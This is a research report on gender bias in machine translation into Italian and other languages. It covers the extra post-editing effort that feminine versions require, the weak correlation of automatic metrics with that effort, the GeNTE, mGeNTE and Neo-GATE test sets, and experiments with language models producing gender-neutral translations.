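The gap would be larger if a company applied the scale to each sentence. In the same sample, the median sentence had an HTER of 14.3 in the feminine and zero in the masculine, and a sentence with no edits is paid at 30% of the full rate. The typical feminine sentence would therefore cost a third more than the masculine one. So some women would probably pay more under this scheme, but €25 is not a reliable estimate of how much more.

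The other common scheme pays a fixed rate per word. The customer pays €177.30 for either version, and the translator gets nothing for the extra corrections the feminine version needs. The team warns that this could tempt translators to correct less than they should. The first scheme compensates translators only partly, although the team considers them compensated. Across the three samples, the feminine versions took 78% longer, but the price under that scheme rises by only 14%.

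### Do automatic scores reflect the effort?

To test whether automatic scores could capture these costs without recruiting dozens of people, the team scored each Google translation with BLEU twice, against a feminine and a masculine reference translation, and compared the gap between the scores with the gap in human effort. If BLEU captured the costs, people should have needed the most extra edits where the score dropped most for the feminine.

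Across individual sentences, the gap in BLEU correlated only weakly with the gaps in edits (−0.19) and time (−0.18). Perfect agreement would be −1, because a higher BLEU score means a better translation, while a higher HTER, the measure of edits, means a worse one. The correlation between COMET and edits was weaker still, at −0.12. In the German sample, BLEU and edits correlated at +0.19, the opposite of the expected direction. The gaps in edits and time correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.54.

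The team concludes that existing measures of gender bias might not reliably reflect the harm to users. This is true for single sentences, but researchers designed BLEU to score whole texts, and it reflected the harm much better over whole samples. Where the English states gender, the BLEU gap was 2.0 points and the HTER gap for professionals was 3.0. The gaps were 6.4 and 4.9 for MuST-SHE, and 9.2 to 11.0 and 9.1 to 13.1 for the three samples that leave gender open. A BLEU gap can therefore suggest which kinds of text will cause more work, but nobody can convert it into hours or euros.

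BLEU was at most 25% lower for the feminine versions, while edits rose by as much as 636%. The team also notes that the gap in automatic scores looks small beside the gap in human editing, but this comparison is misleading because the masculine versions needed so few edits that even a small increase is a large percentage.

A bigger weakness is that the team tested only general quality scores and not gender accuracy, the group's own measure, which might predict users' work better.

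### Would ordinary users face the same costs?

The team chose sentences that always require a choice of gender. These are common in CVs and biographies but less so in most texts, so the extra time per gendered word is easier to apply elsewhere. When the English left gender open, editing the Italian translation took both professionals and students about ten seconds longer per gendered word for the feminine than for the masculine. A woman correcting a page with five such words would spend less than an extra minute on it, but she would have to do this for every new text.

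The instructions also added some work that a woman correcting her own biography wouldn't have, because she would change only the words about herself. Participants had to change the words for everyone whose gender was unspecified, so they made the film professor's students feminine too.

The team used professionals in place of ordinary users because it worried that less experienced people would overlook wrong forms and make the measurements less reliable. It expects the burden to be greater for people who know the languages less well. The harm may be greater, but the editing time may not be, since people don't correct errors they fail to notice. Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues (2025) themselves argue in *Translation in the Hands of Many* that research on professionals cannot directly show what ordinary users need. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), a study of 452 people, most of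 whom knew only some Spanish, found that users put too much trust in faulty translations. A woman who can't read Italian may spend no time on corrections and send out a biography that describes her as a man, a harm the experiment didn't measure.

The team tested only Google Translate, leaving out chatbots because most people still used standard systems for translation. Manna and colleagues found that small language models also default to the masculine, so the gap would probably not disappear with a newer system. But its size could change, since users who think of it can tell a chatbot which gender to use.

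Better editing tools could also reduce the work, because participants had to make every correction by hand. In the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies*, Michal Měchura describes Fairslator, a tool that asks the user about ambiguous words and rewrites the translation to match the answers. Měchura plans a version that offers corrections the user can accept with one click, and notes that Google, Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple have introduced features for switching gender.

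The experiment did not cover non-binary people, because participants' varying familiarity with neutral and new forms would have affected their speed. In *Faster, but not less demanding* (2025), twelve language professionals translated or post-edited three English texts about non-binary people into German. Post-editing was usually faster than translating from scratch, but participants still found it mentally demanding. The study had no masculine versions for comparison, so it doesn't show how much more work a non-binary person faces than a man.

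### Later evidence from users

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 experiment with another system. Other researchers can reanalyse most of it, because FBK has released the corrections and editing times. According to the *Dataset Card for gender-bias-PE data*, FBK is withholding the MuST-SHE part until TED's new policy on the use of its data is clear.

The closest later study, *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), concerns speech. In it, 174 people read out requests in English, such as questions for a pharmacist. One of four systems translated each request into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker answered questions about each translation, and a bilingual checker marked the answers and scored the translation. The original speakers saw these results, then rated on a five-point scale whether they were satisfied with the translation, trusted it and would use it. The speakers found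 only about half of the translations usable.

Automatic scores correlated with the ratings more strongly here than in 2024, at 0.42 to 0.49. The share of questions answered correctly had a higher correlation, 0.63. Speakers had seen the answers before giving their ratings, which may have raised this correlation, but they had also seen the checker's overall score, which correlated at only 0.56. Checking whether particular information came through seems to predict usefulness better than a general score does, which is another reason to test gender accuracy against users' effort.

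Men's ratings were similar across the three groups of speakers, but women's varied. White American women averaged 4.18 and women whose first language was Hindi averaged 3.69, so the ratings don't show a simple disadvantage for women. The Hindi-speaking women also gave lower ratings than the Hindi-speaking men, even though the checkers had scored the women's translations higher. Something other than translation quality must have influenced their ratings. Attanasio and colleagues did not measure whether the translations used the right gender for the speaker.

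## Can machines translate without marking gender?

The post-editing experiment compared only masculine and feminine versions. When the source leaves gender open, a translator can also avoid marking it. The group's 2021 survey had already called for research that looks beyond two genders. One sentence in the group's test data begins "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law". The usual Italian translation starts with *I pensionati*, a masculine plural, and a neutral one starts with *Le persone pensionate* ("pensioned people"). The noun *persona* is grammatically feminine, but Italians use it for people of any gender, so the phrase doesn't present the pensioners as women.

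Neutral wording is sometimes wrong. In "I trust the Commissioner will promise that he will exercise extra vigilance", the word "he" identifies a man, so the masculine *il Commissario* is correct. *Towards Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation*, a doctoral thesis written in the group (Piergentili, 2026), sets out three rules. A translation should not express a gender that the source gives no grounds for. It should express gender that the source indicates, through words like "she" or "Mr", or that other reliable information supplies. It should not carry over masculine words that stand for everybody, so "before men appeared" becomes *prima della comparsa degli esseri umani* ("before human beings appeared"). First names don't count as evidence, since Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany.

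Piergentili makes an exception to the rules for speakers who describe themselves, assuming they chose the word deliberately, and so translates "when I was a freshman in college" with the masculine *uno studente*. But women call themselves freshmen in English too, and this exception would misgender them. The rules are also hard to apply when the clue to a person's gender is in an earlier sentence, because most systems translate one sentence at a time.

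### Neutral wording or new endings?

The other way to avoid masculine and feminine forms is to use neomorphemes, new endings that replace the gendered ones. The thesis illustrates both approaches with the sentence "I like being surrounded by my friends".

| Approach | Italian translation |
|---|---|
| Masculine | Mi piace essere circondato dai miei amici. |
| Neutral wording, short | Mi piace avere persone amiche intorno a me. |
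| Neutral wording, long | Mi piace che intorno a me siano presenti persone che considero mie amiche. |
| Asterisk | Mi piace essere circondat\* da\* mie\* amic\*. |
| Schwa | Mi piace essere circondatə daɜ mieɜ amicɜ. |

Neutral wording stays within standard grammar, and institutions such as the European Parliament recommend it. The main practical objection is wordiness. Italian has no neutral word for a son or daughter, and the only alternative in the thesis is *persona che si è concepita o adottata* ("person who was conceived or adopted"). In formal text, however, the average increase in length is small. Professional translators' neutral versions of ambiguous sentences from the European Parliament averaged 27 words, about 9% more than the gendered versions. Replacing a noun may not be enough, because other words in the sentence can also mark gender. In *Il professore è tenuto a rispondere*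 ("The professor must answer"), a writer can change *professore* to the neutral *insegnante*, but *tenuto* is still masculine.

Some readers seem to accept neutral translations. In *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?*, Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2023) showed 98 people seven English sentences, each with a masculine and a neutral Italian translation. Participants preferred the neutral version in 42.5% of answers and the masculine one in 21%, and rated them equal in 36.5%. Support fell when the neutral wording changed the meaning. For a sentence about refugees, 36.8% preferred the masculine *profughi* and 23.2% preferred the neutral *esuli*, which means "exiles".

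These figures probably overstate support among Italian speakers in general. The team recruited volunteers by email and social media, most of them had a master's degree, and the researchers suspect that participants' views on inclusive language influenced their answers. The sentences also came from EU documents, and participants said they accepted neutral language more readily in formal settings than in informal settings.

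Another objection is that neutral wording hides people. Piergentili compared 15 English and 15 Italian guidelines on inclusive language. The Italian ones mostly cover only women and men, and they often recommend naming women explicitly, with feminine job titles such as *coordinatrice* or double forms such as *i professori e le professoresse*. A phrase like *personale docente* ("teaching staff") removes the masculine default but doesn't make women more visible. Double forms leave out non-binary people. Neutral wording includes them without mentioning them, and some of them prefer new endings because these make their identity explicit.

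New endings have drawn stronger opposition. Critics say that the schwa may cause problems for screen readers and for people with certain reading difficulties, and one calls it "a solution without a problem". Supporters reply that languages change when people need to say new things. The schwa can also be pronounced, unlike the asterisk. For now, people use these forms mostly on social media and in LGBTQ+ communities. The accessibility objection is serious for a system that translates for unknown readers, but weaker when someone asks for these forms in a text about themselves. The group has focused on neutral wording because it suits more kinds of text, and treats new endings as a complement to it.

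### The GeNTE and mGeNTE test sets

A test of neutral translation needs both sentences that leave gender open and sentences that state it, because a system should keep gender when the source states it. In 2023 Piergentili and colleagues released GeNTE, a set of 1,500 English–Italian sentence pairs from Europarl, half of each type. Nearly all the original Italian translations (97.2%) contained gendered forms, so three professional translators wrote neutral versions to give each English sentence both a gendered and a neutral reference translation. When the English stated gender, the translators sometimes had to use forced wording to avoid it, and two of the three gave up on neutralising a sentence about a woman's sister.

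*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) added Spanish, German and Greek. The extended set, mGeNTE, has 1,500 sentences for each of the four language pairs, and 987 of the English sentences appear in all four. The ways to avoid marking gender differ by language. A German translation can render "the pensioners" as *die Menschen in Rente* ("people in retirement"), while Spanish, unlike Italian and German, marks gender even in the word for "we" (*nosotros* or *nosotras*).

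The researchers changed some references from men to women, because few Europarl sentences clearly refer to a woman. They also edited many sentences so that everyone mentioned needs the same treatment. This makes scoring simpler, but it makes the test easier than real translation. A sentence such as "The Commissioner said she would meet the pensioners" needs both a feminine form and a neutral one, and mGeNTE has no sentences like this.

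### How to tell whether a translation is neutral

A sentence can have several correct neutral translations. The three Italian translators independently neutralised the same 200 sentences, and all three wrote the same version of only 13.57% of them. For "all my colleagues", one wrote *altri membri* ("other members"), another *ogni collega* ("each colleague") and the third *tutte le persone con cui lavoro* ("all the people I work with"). Translators agreed about as rarely in Spanish (11%), German (9.3%) and Greek (14.9%). A score that counts words shared with one reference translation will therefore penalise many good neutral translations.

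To test how much this matters, Piergentili and colleagues translated the 200 sentences with Amazon Translate and DeepL, which used gendered forms for all but one of the 100 that leave gender open. The researchers replaced those forms with the translators' neutral wordings, then compared each edited translation with the gendered reference and with neutral references by the other two translators. A useful metric should give the edited translations a higher score against the neutral references. BLEU did so for only about 52% of them, close to chance, although it scored at least 92% of the gendered translations higher against the gendered reference.

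COMET and similar scores, which compare meaning more than exact words, did no better. Overall, they slightly favoured the gendered reference even when the translation was neutral. This is understandable, because *i cittadini* ("the citizens", masculine) and *la cittadinanza* ("the citizenry") mean nearly the same thing, and these scores are designed to give little weight to differences in wording.

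The team's first replacement was a classifier, a program that labels a translation gendered or neutral without using a reference translation. There was hardly any neutral Italian text to train it on, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 write many sentences in sets of three that differed only in how they referred to people, such as *i vicini*, *le vicine* and *il vicinato* for "the neighbours". They then had it rewrite these sentences to add variety, but a check of 100 rewritten sentences suggested that the rewriting had given about 40% of them the wrong gender forms. The classifier still labelled 90% of the DeepL translations and 87% of the Amazon ones correctly, and did about equally well on gendered and neutral text. But it works only for Italian, and because it doesn't receive the English source, it can't detect whether a gendered form was justified.

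The newer method uses a large language model as a judge. The model receives the English source and the translation, lists every phrase that refers to people, and marks each as masculine, feminine or neutral. It then checks whether the source supports any gender it found before labelling the whole sentence. In Piergentili's tests, models judged more accurately when they had to label the phrases first. GPT-4o correctly labelled up to 90.7% of the Italian references in mGeNTE as gendered or neutral, compared with 81.4% for the classifier, which did worse on this larger set than in its first test.

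Savoldi and colleagues then compared GPT-4o's labels with those of native speakers on 1,000 translations produced by language models. GPT-4o agreed with the speakers on 92% of the translations, with agreement ranging from 96% for Spanish to 89% for German and Greek. The overall figure somewhat overstates how well GPT-4o performed. Half of the translations came from sentences that state gender, which the models almost always translated with gendered forms, so gendered translations outnumbered neutral ones and a judge that applied the label "gendered" too often would still score well. Macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives both labels equal weight, was 0.87.

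The judge also assesses only gender. In one example from the thesis, a system translated "three actors in this field", meaning three key players, as *tre persone* ("three people"). Human evaluators called this neutral but unacceptable because it loses the meaning, but neither the classifier nor the judge would penalise it.

### Recognising neutrality and producing it

Savoldi and colleagues used the judge to test five open models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi 4 14B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each model first labelled the English sentence as gendered or neutral, then translated it. Every prompt contained the rules of the task and four worked examples, two gendered and two neutral. The team tried four versions of the prompt, with and without an opening line that described the model as a specialist in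 gender-neutral language, and with and without guidelines such as "use neutral collective nouns".

The models were good at labelling. Averaged over the four languages, macro-F1 was 0.94 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.92 for Gemma, 0.91 for Qwen, and 0.88 for Phi and the smaller Llama. The lowest score for any one language was Phi's 0.83 in Greek.

The models were much less reliable at writing neutral translations. When the source stated gender, they consistently used the right forms. When it didn't, they often labelled the sentence neutral but then translated it with gendered forms, in many cases more than half the time. Only Qwen in Spanish and German and Phi in German followed their own neutral labels more dependably.

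Results were worst in Greek and Italian. The models translate less well into Greek in general, which may explain the Greek results, but they generally translated into Italian as well as into Spanish. Prompts with both the opening line and the guidelines worked best, especially for the larger models. Without either, Llama 3.3 70B did no better than the small models, while Qwen still did fairly well.

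In an earlier experiment in the thesis, GPT-4 translated ambiguous sentences into Italian after receiving worked examples of neutral translation. Experts judged 740 of the 1,080 translations fully neutral, a far higher share than Amazon Translate and DeepL achieved without instructions. The remaining translations, nearly a third, contained at least one gendered expression.

To find out why recognition and translation diverged, Savoldi and colleagues ran an attribution analysis on Qwen, the best of the five models at neutral translation. The method scores each word or word fragment in the prompt by how much it contributed to a particular part of the output. The researchers then counted how often each part of the prompt ranked among the top ten contributors, first for the label and then for the translation.

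The task rules influenced the label far more than anything else. Gendered words in the source, such as "he" and "her", also ranked high, but the source sentence contributed very little when the right label was "neutral". The model apparently chose "neutral" when it detected no gendered words. This shortcut works well on mGeNTE, where each sentence requires either a gendered or a neutral translation, so the high recognition scores may not carry over to sentences that require both.

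To see what influenced the translation, the team compared every part of the prompt except the source sentence, which always contributes most. Of these parts, the guidelines, the rules and the neutral translations in the worked examples contributed most. The label "neutral", which the model had just written, contributed about the same amount whether the translation turned out neutral or gendered. So the label did little to steer the translation, which is consistent with the models often contradicting it. The analysis covers only one model. It also scores whole translations, although gender usually affects only a few words, and this could make the results less precise.

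All five models are now about two years old, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The experiment shows that a model can recognise an ambiguous sentence and still fail to translate it neutrally, but it can't show how often systems available in late 2026 do this.

### Translating with new endings

Piergentili's Neo-GATE is a separate test for neomorphemes. It pairs 841 English sentences that don't specify gender with Italian references that have placeholders for the endings. Researchers can replace the placeholders with asterisks, schwas or any other form, which is useful because Italian speakers haven't settled on one. With the schwa, "The department chair said they might hire new professors" becomes *Lə direttorə del dipartimento ha detto che potrebbero assumere nuovɜ professorɜ*.

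The scoring adapts term coverage and gender accuracy, which Gaido and colleagues developed for MuST-SHE, but counts only the new ending as correct. The overall score is the two multiplied together. A system with 70% accuracy and 80% coverage gets 56%, which is higher than the 45% for a system with 90% accuracy and 50% coverage, because it handles more of the text correctly.

A further measure, mis-generation, catches new endings in the wrong places:

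mis-generation = (all new endings in the output − correct new endings) / annotated words

The sentence about the department chair has four annotated words. If a system got all four right but also wrote *dipartimentə*, adding a gender-inclusive ending to the word for "department", its accuracy would be 100% and its mis-generation 25%.

In the thesis's experiments, the open model Mixtral put schwas in words that shouldn't have them, even when given a worked example. This may be partly because language models process words in fragments learned from common text, and unusual forms break into fragments that are rare in the model's training data. Researchers have found this with new English pronouns such as "xe". In early results from CALAMITA, an Italian project for testing language models that uses both GeNTE and Neo-GATE, models also defaulted to masculine forms and had trouble producing inclusive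 ones.

### A trial at an e-learning company

Piergentili also worked with Piazza Copernico, an Italian e-learning company, to test how well language models rewrite Italian text in gender-neutral Italian. The experiments compared models given worked examples with models given extra training, and scored each rewrite for neutrality and for how well it kept the original meaning. Among the open models that worked from examples alone, Llama 3.3 70B did best. Inclusively, an existing program built for this task, had only limited success.

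The models also had to find the sentences that needed rewriting. The large language models had trouble spotting gendered sentences, while a small classifier trained for this gave the most balanced results. Language models used earlier to evaluate translations had tended to make the opposite mistake, labeling neutral sentences as gendered. A model that evaluates parliamentary speeches well may therefore need to be checked again before a company uses it on other material.

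Piergentili interviewed a manager, a developer and a content designer about what such a writing aid should do. The interviews led to three requirements: users should control the changes, the program should explain its suggestions, and it should work with the authoring tools writers already use. The sample is small and from one company, but the request for control makes sense because models in the other experiments left gendered words in place and sometimes lost the meaning when they removed them.
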